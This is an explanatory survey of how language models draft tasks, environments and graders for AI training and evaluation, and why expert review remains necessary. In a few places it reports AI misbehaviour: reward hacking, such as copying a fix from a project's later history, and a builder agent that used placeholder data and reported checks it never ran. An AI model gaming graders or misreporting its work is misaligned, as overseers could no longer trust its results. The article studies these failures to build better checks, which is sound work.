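# How language models help build evaluation and training tasks, and why experts must still judge the hardest ones

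## What tasks, environments and graders are, and what a model's frontier means

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and writes replies to the text it is given. It can also run code, click through websites and edit files when connected to other software. The companies that build these models train and test them on *tasks*, each of which combines an instruction with a way of scoring the result. The model works inside an *environment*, which is the set of files, software and actions available to it, and a *grader* assigns the score. Language models now draft much of this material, and human experts correct and approve it.

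Most of the trade in tasks is private, so outsiders learn about it mainly by asking the people in it. In January 2026 Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reported what they heard from 18 people at startups that build environments, at the labs with the most capable models, and at newer labs. Nine spoke with them on calls and nine answered by text or email. Four more people checked the findings but didn't add to them. The sample is small, the quotations are anonymous, and some of the speakers sell the product they are describing. The report is decent evidence of how practitioners use their words and what worries them, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

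One of their examples is a spreadsheet task. The instruction is to make a pivot table (a table that groups and totals the rows of a larger one) showing revenue by region from a raw dataset. The environment is an imitation of Excel with realistic functions. The grader compares the model's table with a *reference answer*, an answer someone has already accepted as correct. One such environment can serve hundreds of spreadsheet tasks. Coding tasks more often each have their own environment, because setting up a software project in a given state takes little effort.

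*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a rule for what the model observes, and a reward function that turns a state and an action into a number. The definition also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the spreadsheet case, the state is everything in the workbook, the actions are clicks and keystrokes, the observation is whatever part of the sheet the model can see, and the reward is the grader's score. This definition puts the reward inside the environment, but people who build tasks mostly attach the grader to the task, which is more convenient when one workbook is used for many different questions.

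A grader that reads only a model's final message will pass a model that falsely claims success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of booking a flight. The model may end its work by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### From attempts to a score, and from scores to training

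Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Developers therefore run each task many times. One complete try is an *attempt* (also called a "rollout" or "trial"), and the share of attempts that succeed is the model's *pass rate* on that task.

When the aim is to measure the model, little remains after this except deciding how to summarise the results. Anthropic describes two summaries that can lead to opposite conclusions: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model passes 75% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 98% of the time, but all three will succeed only about 42% of the time. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, while a customer who gets one reply cares much more about pass^k.

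When labs train a model, they use the same scores to change its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. This is reinforcement learning, and according to Barber and Denain it is the main use of the tasks that labs buy. An employee of one startup guessed that requests for reinforcement learning tasks outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one. Labs also keep successful attempts and train the model to imitate them, which needs only one good attempt per task.

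A common training method, group relative policy optimization, works by comparison. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and the grader scores each. The method then gives every attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + a tiny constant)

Suppose the model tries the pivot table task eight times and passes twice, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. The update makes the words and actions in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

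Now suppose all eight fail. Every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the weights do not change. The same happens if all eight pass. In training runs on two small models, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of the questions had one of these two outcomes, so the computing time spent on them taught the models nothing. They also derived an upper limit on the size of the update. With c passes and m fails, the limit is proportional to cm/(c + m)², which is 0.25 when four of eight attempts pass, about 0.11 when one does, and zero when none does. The actual update also depends on how much the passing attempts differ from the failing ones. When the pass rate is just above zero, the training signal is poor because, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes, it rests on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed.

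Long tasks easily fall into the dead zone. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a simple chain in which the model must choose the right action at every step. If there are ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. With attempts sampled in groups of eight, the model would need about 128 groups, on average, to succeed once.

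A task that the model always fails can still be useful for training, but the signal has to come from information that the final pass-or-fail scores leave out. The same work on all-failed groups uses how far the failed attempts got. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to a handful of problems near the limit of what each model could do, then went back to ordinary reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average.

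### Who or what does the grading

A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. Graders differ in speed, price and, most importantly here, the knowledge they require.

A grading program doesn't need to understand the subject, because someone has already given it what it needs, such as the expected figure, the tests that the code must pass and how much rounding to allow. If that person made a mistake, the program will repeat it every time. Anthropic mentions a grader whose expected answer was 96.124991… and which penalised the answer 96.12.

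A *model judge* is a language model used as a grader. It can grade essays, slide decks and other work that has many acceptable forms. It usually gets a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria) or a reference answer, and how much knowledge it needs depends heavily on what these contain. For example, checking whether a company valuation states a discount rate of 9% only requires careful reading, while checking whether 9% is defensible for that company requires knowledge of finance. Each check can be a single line in a rubric, and the two lines look much alike.

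A human grader needs knowledge of the field, time, and often the tools of the trade. The Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, relies on human graders. One project is to make a new 3D model and photorealistic renders of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that evaluators compare the model's files with those a paid professional delivered and decide whether the model's work is at least as good.

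Many tasks use more than one grader. For code, a test suite typically determines whether the program works, and a model judge uses a rubric to score how well it is written. Anthropic recommends using programs as graders where possible, model judges where necessary, and people judiciously, partly to check that the model judges agree with them.

All three can also give a high score to a model that has not done what the task was meant to require. This is called *reward hacking*, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked robustness against it as the most important quality of a good task. In one form they describe, a model asked to fix a bug finds the fix in the project's later history and copies it.

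### The frontier

A model's *frontier* is the range of difficulty at which its success becomes rare or unreliable. Pass rate is the natural way to locate it, but researchers set very different limits. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a study of how reasoning fails on logic puzzles, puts the frontier where a model gets between 30% and 90% right. It sets this range separately for each model and calls it an ad hoc rule. Cai and colleagues count attempts until the first success, and they label a problem "Frontier" if it takes between 33 and 256 attempts and "Beyond" if it is still unsolved after 256. So a problem that a model solves about once in a hundred tries is on the frontier as Cai and colleagues define it, but far past the frontier in *The Tell-Tale Trace*.

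*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) goes further and defines the boundary as the set of problems that a model can solve at least once given unlimited attempts. This is useful for asking whether training has taught a model something new or has only made it more reliable at what it could already do. As a yardstick it is very generous, since a system that picks its words partly at random will stumble on almost any short answer eventually. Nobody can run unlimited attempts anyway. Any measured frontier belongs to a model with a particular number of tries, a particular budget and particular software around it. (Which pass rates make a task worth keeping is a separate, practical matter.)

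The frontier also varies between fields, and it does not track how long the work takes people. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still cannot transcribe a piece of music.

The frontier moves so fast that a task written for it in January could be routine by autumn. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from Epoch AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 reached 88%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had scored 98% by September.

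Around and past the frontier it helps to sort tasks by who has managed to do them.

**Tasks the model sometimes solves.** *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 software tasks. Each is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests in which the model must build on its own earlier code. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts. Given four attempts per task, it completed 31.9% of the tasks at least once.

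**Tasks the model never solves but experts do.** On 38 of those 69 tasks, all nine models failed all four attempts, although every step has a reference solution, so the work can be done. A model with a true pass rate of 10% has about a two-in-three chance of failing four times in a row, so some of the 38 may belong in the group above. The Remote Labor Index is clearer evidence of what experts can do, because a professional had finished every project in it. Fable 5, the best model in the mid-2026 results, equalled or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects.

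**Tasks no one has solved.** Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 significant questions posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. All were open as of August 2026. A solution counts only if the model writes it in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check. Given one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Further attempts, most with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. It solved two of the five in every attempt (six of six and four of four) and two others in only one of three attempts each.

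The groups record who has succeeded so far and don't rank problems by difficulty. One model succeeded six times out of six on a problem that had defeated every mathematician who tried it, while the same year's models could not finish jobs that freelancers complete for a fee. Problems also move between groups. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems shows two leaving the unsolved group in two days of August 2026. Epoch AI provisionally credited one to AI and the other to people, who said that nobody could draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's.

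### The claim about experts

Models can draft tasks, environments and rubrics. But when this material is at or beyond a model's frontier and there is no easy way to check it or the answers to it, judging their quality takes someone who knows more than the model.

An easy check is a procedure whose result people can trust without being able to do the task themselves, such as running a sound test suite or checking a proof in Lean. Lean can check a proof of an Erdős problem, however hard the problem, but experts must still judge whether the Lean statement matches the problem Erdős posed. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI found no errors in its first review and is looking for more experts to check them.

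"The model" means the one whose frontier is being discussed. A stronger model may well know more than a weaker one and be able to grade it, so the claim applies most strongly to the strongest models, since there is no better model to grade them. "Knows more" has to mean knowing more about the task at hand. A bookkeeper who knows far less than a model about nearly everything may still know what a particular client's accounts should look like.

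The claim that experts must still judge the hardest tasks could be wrong in two ways. On tasks that the models themselves fail, model judges might agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, which would make the experts unnecessary. Or experts, like the models, might be unable to tell good work from bad on these tasks, in which case hiring them would not help.

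## How models draft tasks for experts to correct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) described an early method for having a model write tasks. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, eight instructions at a time (six by people and two from its own earlier output) and asked it for more. GPT-3 then wrote example inputs and outputs for each new instruction. After filtering, 52,445 instructions remained.

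One author checked a sample of 200 tasks. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and all parts of the task were valid in 54%. GPT-3 was much better at writing tasks than at answering them. Although a test with that many wrong answers would be useless, the set still worked for training. Training GPT-3 on all of it, including the faulty examples, raised its score on unseen tasks by 33 points.

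*Evol-Instruct*, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), uses a model to make existing instructions harder. The model rewrites each one, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and most rewrites can add only 10 to 20 words. It also writes some new instructions on rarer subjects. Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000. The method discards an instruction if the model's reply is short and contains the word "sorry", which is taken as a sign that the model struggled to answer. This filter probably removed some instructions because they were too hard for the model, along with others that made no sense.

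Also in 2022, Anthropic had models write tests of how models behave. Its newer tool for this is Bloom. A researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom writes many scenarios that might bring it out, then measures how often and how severely it occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found that the tool's scores correlated strongly with their own hand labels. With Petri, another Anthropic tool, the user supplies the scenarios instead, and Petri scores many behaviours at once.

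The biggest change since 2022 is how much the model drafts. Instructions in Self-Instruct averaged 16 words and outputs averaged 19. A draft today may include an instruction, dozens of files, working software and a grader.

### From source material to an accepted task

Drafting starts with source material or a brief, which ties the model to real work. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) began with job roles such as finance operator and healthcare administrator. They broke each role's daily work into short briefs that specify a goal, the business applications involved and how someone could verify the result. *TSNBench* (2026), a test about computer networks that must deliver data on time, used research papers and gave each paper to one model. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) had models simulate whole organisations, then picked tasks from the work the simulated employees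 delegated. The main risk at this step is that the source determines which tasks get written. A model working from research papers will write questions about what researchers publish, which may not be what engineers need to know.

The model then turns the source into a first draft. For SaaS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a template with a scenario, a goal, reference steps and an expected outcome, then filled it in with accounts, records and files from the actual applications. These drafts have many ordinary faults. *DisastQA* (2026), a test on disaster management, estimates that 15–20% of its model drafts contained factual errors and 10–15% were ambiguous. In about a quarter of the multiple-choice drafts, the wrong options were too weak to separate good answers from bad. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a collection of practical advice on building tests, criticizes people who ask a model for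 task instructions and submit the output unedited.

One draft can yield many variations with different names, facts or constraints, but they may differ only on the surface. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests whether models apply the version of a law that was in force at the relevant time. It counts 39 of its 312 final questions as duplicates because they concern the same amendment to the same provision as other questions, even though the stories, people and dates differ.

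Programs that remove duplicates would easily miss tasks that tell different stories but test the same point. Self-Instruct used ROUGE-L, a score for how many words two texts share in the same order, and rejected any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one. *SeRL* (2025) still used that threshold three years later. Newer systems convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists, which catches paraphrases. Two stories about a tenant and a shopkeeper could still look quite different by this measure, and it takes some legal knowledge to see that they depend on the same legal point.

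Next, models attempt the drafts. SeRL does this without reference answers. It samples several answers to each question and discards the question if almost all of them agree or almost none do. Low agreement can mean that a question is very hard or that it is broken, and the filter removes both kinds. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) uses trial attempts to find faulty tasks. Two models ran 2,125 editing tasks five times each, making a change to a document and then reversing it. Where both models scored below 80%, a language model decided whether the problem lay in the grader, the instruction or the models that had made the attempts. Faulty tasks were repaired or deleted, and the trials were run again. This judgment is difficult for tasks near the limit of what models can do, because the model has to decide whether a task is possible when it may be unable to do the task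 itself.

Experts then correct what is left, although some projects bring them in earlier. For SaaS-Bench, one group of experts looked for ambiguity, missing information and results that nobody could verify. Another group accepted each draft, rejected it or sent it back to the model with instructions, up to a fixed number of times. Wei and colleagues had 71 experts comment on tasks and suggest what to edit, remove, merge or split in the rubrics.

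*Good Benchmarks* argues that experts in a field are great at finding problems but can rarely certify a task as correct, because they aren't used to thinking about all the ways a model might legitimately reach the answer, or cheat. It also describes task writers who keep adjusting a task to satisfy a reviewer or an AI checker until it meets every requirement but has become artificial.

In the last step, experts decide whether to accept each task. For SaaS-Bench, they first reviewed each task as written, then ran it and compared what happened with the grading program's output. Only tasks that passed both checks entered the test. Any fault missed at this step will affect every score the task produces.

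### Difficulty that lies only in the wording

When a model writes a supposedly hard task in one pass, models of the same class can often solve it, however convoluted the wording. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, call this difficulty "largely cosmetic" because it is all in the text. For example, finding 15% of 80 takes the same calculation when the problem is presented as a long story about a disputed discount at a bakery. The model that wrote the story could pick out the calculation, and so can another model of similar ability. Writing a task in one pass also leaves the right answer unsettled, so a person or a model judge has to work it out afterwards.

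AutoGym, a system Amazon released in September 2026, starts by planning each task's solution. A model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the experiments) writes a *blueprint* that specifies which facts the solver will need, where each will be, how they lead to the answer and what the grader will check. The system then builds an environment that matches the blueprint.

In one example, a procurement manager wants to know whether his company's Asia-Pacific vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". According to the blueprint, this means calculating what share of third-quarter deliveries from his metals suppliers in that region arrived on time, and comparing it with the company's target. The target is in a table of 200 policies, which also has an 85% target for a different measure. The calculation needs 96 of the delivery log's 800 rows, and the log displays only 50 at a time. Eight other rows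 belong to vendors that have moved to another region, and twelve carry a retired product label.

Once this data exists, the system calculates that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, were on time, against a target of 90%. A model that used the wrong target would still correctly conclude that the vendors are falling short, so the grader checks the target separately.

A solver that interprets the question correctly still has to do all this work. AutoGym also uses vague wording, and a setting controls how much the question leaves out. At a high setting, a question about dropout rates on a nursing course becomes "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?", where ACEN is the course's accreditor. The system records everything it removes and confirms that the solver can find it in the environment. It is harder to confirm that a sensible reader would take the question as intended. The model under test gets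 only the question and the environment, and it has to infer that "our vendors" means the metals suppliers. Someone who works in procurement would be a good judge of whether that is fair.

Noronha and colleagues first tested the system on office work, with seven tools for jobs such as reading spreadsheets and looking up contacts. Claude Opus 4.6 and a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each task. A task counted as hard for a model if the model's average score on it was below 0.30, medium if the score was at least 0.30 but below 0.80, and easy if it was 0.80 or above. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each band.

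| Tasks | Opus 4.6: hard / medium / easy | gpt-oss-120b: hard / medium / easy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts (300) | 21.5 / 12.4 / 66.1 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| Agent World Model, an earlier generator (217) | 4 / 6 / 90 | 9 / 13 / 78 |
| AutoGym, easier settings (297) | 10 / 34.7 / 55.3 | 33.4 / 40.5 / 26.1 |
| AutoGym, harder settings (280) | 39 / 10 / 51 | 70 / 17 / 13 |

On AutoGym's harder settings, the share of tasks that were hard for Opus was nearly twice as high as among the experts' tasks. Sonnet, the weaker of the two Claude models, wrote the AutoGym tasks, so a model can evidently write tasks that are hard for a stronger one. The model writing a task has an advantage because it chooses where to hide what the other model must find.

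The results are less conclusive about the blueprint itself. Agent World Model also builds its tasks in stages, so its 4% doesn't show what one-pass writing would produce. A cleaner test would remove the blueprint and change nothing else. The medium band is the most useful for reinforcement learning, which needs a mix of passes and fails. For Opus, the easier settings put over three times as large a share of tasks in that band.

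Many of the tasks that looked hard were broken. Before repairs, about 200 of the 350 tasks drafted on the harder settings (57%) were hard for Opus. After three rounds of repair and the removal of 70 tasks, about 109 hard ones remained, while the number of easy ones had risen from 105 to about 143. Human inspectors then confirmed for every remaining task that the solver could reach the answer, that the false leads didn't block every route to it, and that the grader matched the task's meaning. A language model scored the realism of the environments at 86 out of 100 and that of the imitation tools at 78.

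For the second evaluation, AutoGym wrote 100 tasks about dates, time zones and schedules, because an analysis of failed attempts by gpt-oss-120b showed that it often made mistakes with them. AutoGym kept 92 of the tasks. Of these, 41% were hard or medium for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 11% for Opus. The researchers inspected the ten tasks that were hard or medium for Opus and judged all of them well-formed. This is good evidence that a stronger model can write useful practice tasks for a weaker one, but we can infer little from it about the strongest models.

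AutoGym works best when a program can calculate the answer from data. For open-ended work, it relies partly on model judges. The blueprint must also define a correct solution, and planning the task won't help a model that can't define one.

### Starting from the work that people need done

In *NexForge*, Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026) focus more on which tasks get written than on how hard each one is. They argue that a model given a code repository tends to propose whatever tasks the repository makes easy, such as fixing a failing test. Their system, released in July 2026, instead starts from a paragraph describing the work a model should learn to do.

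From this paragraph, a model with web access researches what the work involves. It draws up weighted lists of task types, products, sources and software, and a separate collection of working situations. The system combines a situation with compatible items from the lists before it looks for files. One situation involved pMARS, a program for running tournaments between small competing programs. The system had already chosen a build task, so it specified a version of pMARS that could be compiled offline for another platform, then gathered the source code.

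When Zhao and colleagues removed the lists and let the model choose tasks freely, software engineering rose from 54% to 78.5% of the tasks, and system administration fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The effect on training was less clear, because models trained on 2,000 tasks from each version scored 43.8% and 40.2% on a test of command-line work, with margins of error of four or five points each.

NexForge packages contain no reference answers or graders. A stronger model attempts each one, and the model in training learns to imitate those attempts, including some unfinished ones. That is enough for imitation, but using the packages as a test would require adding a way to score them.

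The authors inspected 100 packages by hand. They rated each from 1 to 5 on the clarity of its instructions, the completeness of its materials, whether it ran, whether its difficulty was appropriate and whether it revealed the solution. Most packages scored at least 4 on every criterion, and none scored below 3 on any.

Tasks lost points most often on difficulty, because a few contained more work than their stated hours allowed. This is probably because the prompts specify that an expert should need "at least" a given number of hours but set no upper limit, so a model that follows them will tend to overshoot. The hours come from a preset mix of difficulties, not from timing anyone at work. NexForge's office tasks range over law, accounting, healthcare administration and video production. AI researchers can only estimate how long a professional in those fields would take, whereas an accountant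 could probably see at a glance that an accounting task labelled as four hours would take two days.

### What experts change and how much they reject

The highest clear rejection rate comes from law. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, models wrote 697 questions with answers, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312. They rejected the other 55% for four main reasons. Some amendments had changed only the wording of the law. Some questions combined several questions in one. Others had the same outcome under the old and new versions of the law, which defeated the purpose of the test, and some answers were legally wrong. A careful reader with no legal training would notice only the combined questions.

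Three professors and two postdoctoral researchers reviewed the 1,326 multiple-choice questions that models drafted for *TSNBench*. They removed 387 (29%) and revised 185 (14%). They also removed questions on which they couldn't agree, so not every removal reflects a mistake by the models.

Physicians changed much less in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of an existing medical test. Of 1,030 rubric criteria that a model had translated and adapted, they rewrote 45 and deleted 5. For another 135, they preferred a plain translation to the model's adaptation. Other physicians later requested fixes to 5% of the adopted model drafts and to 3 of the 45 physician rewrites. The drafting task was much easier here because the model was adapting existing criteria.

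At the other extreme, three experts reviewed questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had written from financial reports for *FinCutBench* (2026), and a majority approved every one, including all the first drafts they saw. At least one expert dissented on only 4 of the 126 final questions. Three drafts did change, but during quality control, and the experts had already accepted the one that an automated check had flagged over its dates. With no rejected drafts in the sample, there is no way to tell whether these experts would have caught a bad one. (Reviewers' tendency to accept what is in front of them is a problem in its own right.)

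These figures are not evidence that drafts are improving, because the projects used different models, subjects and standards, and some counts mix several causes. Wei and colleagues, for instance, published 406 of the 1,051 candidate tasks for which they had review records. They chose those 406 partly by using trial results from models, so the experts didn't necessarily reject the other 645.

Projects that accept tasks automatically give some idea of what experts would find. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) builds coding tasks and screens them without human review. Three engineers rated a random sample of 30, with one engineer per task, and found 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Four of the poor tasks were unclear or left out something the solver needed. The engineers thought the grader's verdict was wrong in five cases, and in all five the grader had failed a solution for lacking details that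 weren't in the instructions. The automatic screening compares how different models perform, so it can't detect a fault that lowers every model's score equally.

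## How models build environments and test that they work

A drafted task can't be used until the things it mentions exist. For a task like finding the cheapest apartment in a city, a developer needs a website that lists apartments, a working sort button, and a way to check the model's answer. Setting up one complex application by hand often takes experts weeks, so developers increasingly have models write the code for the environment too.

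Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, copied real websites so that models could practise without disturbing real users or running into bot defences. Their system gives screenshots of a site to a coding model, GPT-5.2, which writes the copy's code, a database and a library of Python functions that read the database directly. The model also writes scripts to start and reset the copy, so every attempt begins from the same state. Then it opens the copy in a browser, tries it and fixes whatever doesn't work.

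One task on a copy of apartments.com is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price from low to high and give the name and minimum monthly price of the first one. A model writes both this instruction and a short program that uses the Python library to request the listings in that order and return the details of the first. The task is valid only if the program runs, and its result then becomes the reference answer. Here, the grader requires a reply that includes the name "Reed-Hill Apartments". AutoGym also calculates its answers from data it has created. For a task that changes something, such as placing an order, a grader can instead check the database for the resulting change.

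The validation program can get data without going through the web pages, which are all the model under test can use. This makes the answer easy to find, but the program can miss two kinds of error. It checks that the answer is in the database but not that a visitor can reach it, so it would still run on a site whose sort button doesn't work. And if the library and the page share a faulty sorting function, both will put the same wrong apartment first and the grader will accept it.

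The system produced 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, at an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site. In an analysis of 136 sites, 39 had failed, most often because the setup was incomplete (a missing startup script, for example). Four graduate students with a computer science background then rated 30 cases, with two students rating each case. 90% of the tasks could run as described, but only 76% of the graders judged completion correctly. Graders usually erred because a reset had refilled the database with different random data, so the stored answer was out of date. Rerunning the validation program catches this.

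Like the error-ridden Self-Instruct data, the set still worked for training. After Chae and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own successful attempts, its success rate on a separate set of web tasks rose from 7.9% to 13.9%.

### Finding and repairing broken websites

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often model-built websites are broken. They had a model generate 500 websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks. They counted a task as feasible if some sequence of available actions, up to a set length, would complete it. In the raw sites, 48.6% of tasks were feasible.

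One of the others was "Buy a wireless mouse under $30 and place the order." The pages looked fine, but the site had no route to the cart, and the mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the screen but not the database. The grader checked for an order marked as placed, and no button on the site could mark one that way, so a model could do everything right and still fail.

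The system looks for defects in three ways. Ordinary code finds the simplest, such as links to missing pages, unreachable pages and values of the wrong type. Four GPT-4 checkers, each with its own instructions, look for problems that take some understanding to spot, including placeholder text, birth dates in the future and prices that differ between pages. Finally, a search tests whether the task is feasible. From the task's starting state, it tries every available action, then every action available after each of those, and so on. The task is feasible if the search reaches a state that satisfies the end condition before hitting the step limit; otherwise, something is blocking the task.

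The system then edits the faulty part and rechecks the pages and tasks around it. Often it changes the site to suit the task, for example by adding the missing button. Three rounds of repair cut the average number of defects per site from 12.4 to 4.2 and raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%. Further rounds added little. The table compares the finished process with simpler kinds of checking, and its last column gives the share of tasks that human testers completed.

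| Checking before repair | Defects per site | Feasible tasks | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary code only | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 checker | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full process | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

With ordinary code alone, slightly more tasks became feasible, but people completed fewer of them, so a site can become harder to use even as it passes more automatic checks. People may have completed fewer tasks because a repaired link can lead them further into a process that is still broken at the end.

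The 94.8% might also be too high, because the same search guided the repairs and measured their success. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second, different search, which found 92.9% of a fresh sample feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand, and 91.7% worked. To test the checkers, they labelled 1,286 defects in 80 raw sites. The full set of checkers found 87% of these, while ordinary code found 39%.

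They then trained a very small neural network on the sites and tried it on three outside tests of web tasks. After training on raw sites, it completed 12.4% of tasks from WebArena, 29.6% from WebShop and 38.9% from MiniWoB++. The full method, which repaired the sites and also gave credit for partial progress, such as putting the right product in the cart, raised these figures to 18.6%, 43.8% and 55.4%. Repairing the sites accounted for only part of the gain. When the network got credit only for finishing, training on repaired sites gave 14.7%, 37.2% and 48.5%. The WebArena improvement from repairs alone, from 12.4% to 14.7%, is too small to distinguish from chance.

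To find the most damaging defects, the researchers put them back into repaired sites one type at a time. Bad content, such as a malformed date, was the most common type in raw sites but often did little harm. Missing submit buttons and impossible end conditions were rarer but did much more harm. They lower a model's score for doing the right thing, and no one can tell from the score that the site was at fault.

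### One agent builds and another audits

In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) built environments around real software instead of imitations. The 200 applications range from office programs to tools for radiology and astronomy. For each application, a coding agent (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which could run commands and use a screen) wrote one script to install it, another to load realistic data and a third to set up the starting state for a particular task.

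When unsupervised, the builder agent often stopped early. It filled applications with placeholder data, left them on a setup wizard or reported checks it had never done. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore required it to supply screenshots, logs and data outputs as evidence. A second agent, the auditor, reviews this evidence using a checklist. The auditor has the same tools as the builder but is instructed to act as an adversary. It reads the scripts and can run the environment itself. It sends the problems it finds back to the builder, and the cycle repeats. The builder also records what went wrong and what fixed it, so that later builds go faster.

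A screenshot can show that a program crashed, whatever the builder wrote about it, but screenshots are less useful for checking data. In an environment for OpenELIS, a laboratory information system, code comments attributed the patient records to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When the same model built and audited the environment, the audit accepted the records as realistic. A different model read the script and found that the builder had typed them in. Across ten applications, using a different model as auditor found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment. Most of the additional problems were minor, and both kinds of audit caught all the critical ones.

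Checking the tasks was less thorough. An agent wrote about five tasks per application and ran them. A cheaper model then used these as examples to write about 75 more, without running anything. The system launched each new task, and a model that can read images compared the opening screen with the instruction. In a trial on ten applications, the screen matched the instruction for 88.9% of tasks written from examples and 55.2% of tasks written without them. After filtering, 12,103 tasks remained. Checking the opening screen is a much weaker test than the feasibility search, since it doesn't show that anyone can finish the task. The researchers checked every task in a separate set of 200 very long ones by hand.

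Graders were again the weak point. On 60 attempts, grading scripts written by a model agreed with human verdicts only 43.3% of the time, mainly because the scripts couldn't read the files the applications produced. A model judge agreed 93.3% of the time when it had a checklist and the known answers, such as the location of a tumour in a medical scan. This is evidence against model-written scripts, not against grading by program in general, and the paper suggests that people could write better scripts. The results also suggest a trade-off between realism and ease of grading. A model that invents a website also decides how its data is stored, which makes the data easier to check than the files of real software, but real software is more lifelike.

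### Trying each task before accepting it

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, build more of the checking into the tasks. Their system, released in October 2026, simulates a whole personal computer. A model invents a person with a job, contacts and ongoing projects, then adds the websites, messages and files that this person would accumulate day by day. The system has 36 such people and 640 saved states, each showing the computer at the end of one day.

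Each day must pass several checks before the next can build on it. The system runs the day's script twice from the same starting point, and the results must be identical. It then starts everything up, logs in to every account and confirms that the promised files and records exist. A separate agent compares the result with the day's plan.

One of the invented people is an audio-visual technician fitting out a sports bar. In one task, the model must confirm the client's approval in a chat, compare surge protectors using three local files and put the best one in an online shopping cart. Two products have the same listed specifications, and only the photographs show which has the white body and digital display that the technician wants. The model must then write a note and message a colleague.

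To test a task, the system has various open-source models attempt it six times, three times with a hint and three without. Three graders score every attempt: a program, a model judge that reads the record of what happened, and an agent that inspects the computer before and after. The task must then pass five checks:

- All three graders agree on all six attempts.
- The program fails the untouched computer, so a model can't pass by doing nothing.
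- At least one attempt succeeds.
- At least one of the three attempts without a hint fails, so the task isn't too easy.
- The agent keeps to its verdict, after looking at the evidence again, when told that an audit reached the opposite one.

The last check exists because language models tend to defer to whoever is addressing them, and the system relies on the agent's verdicts to correct the grading program. The surge protector task passed all five checks, and the only successful attempt at it used a hint.

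A task that fails a check goes back for revision. The system accepted 53% of candidates, after an average of 2.5 rounds of revision per task, producing 341 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is stronger than any of the models that built and tested the tasks, solves about 60% of them.

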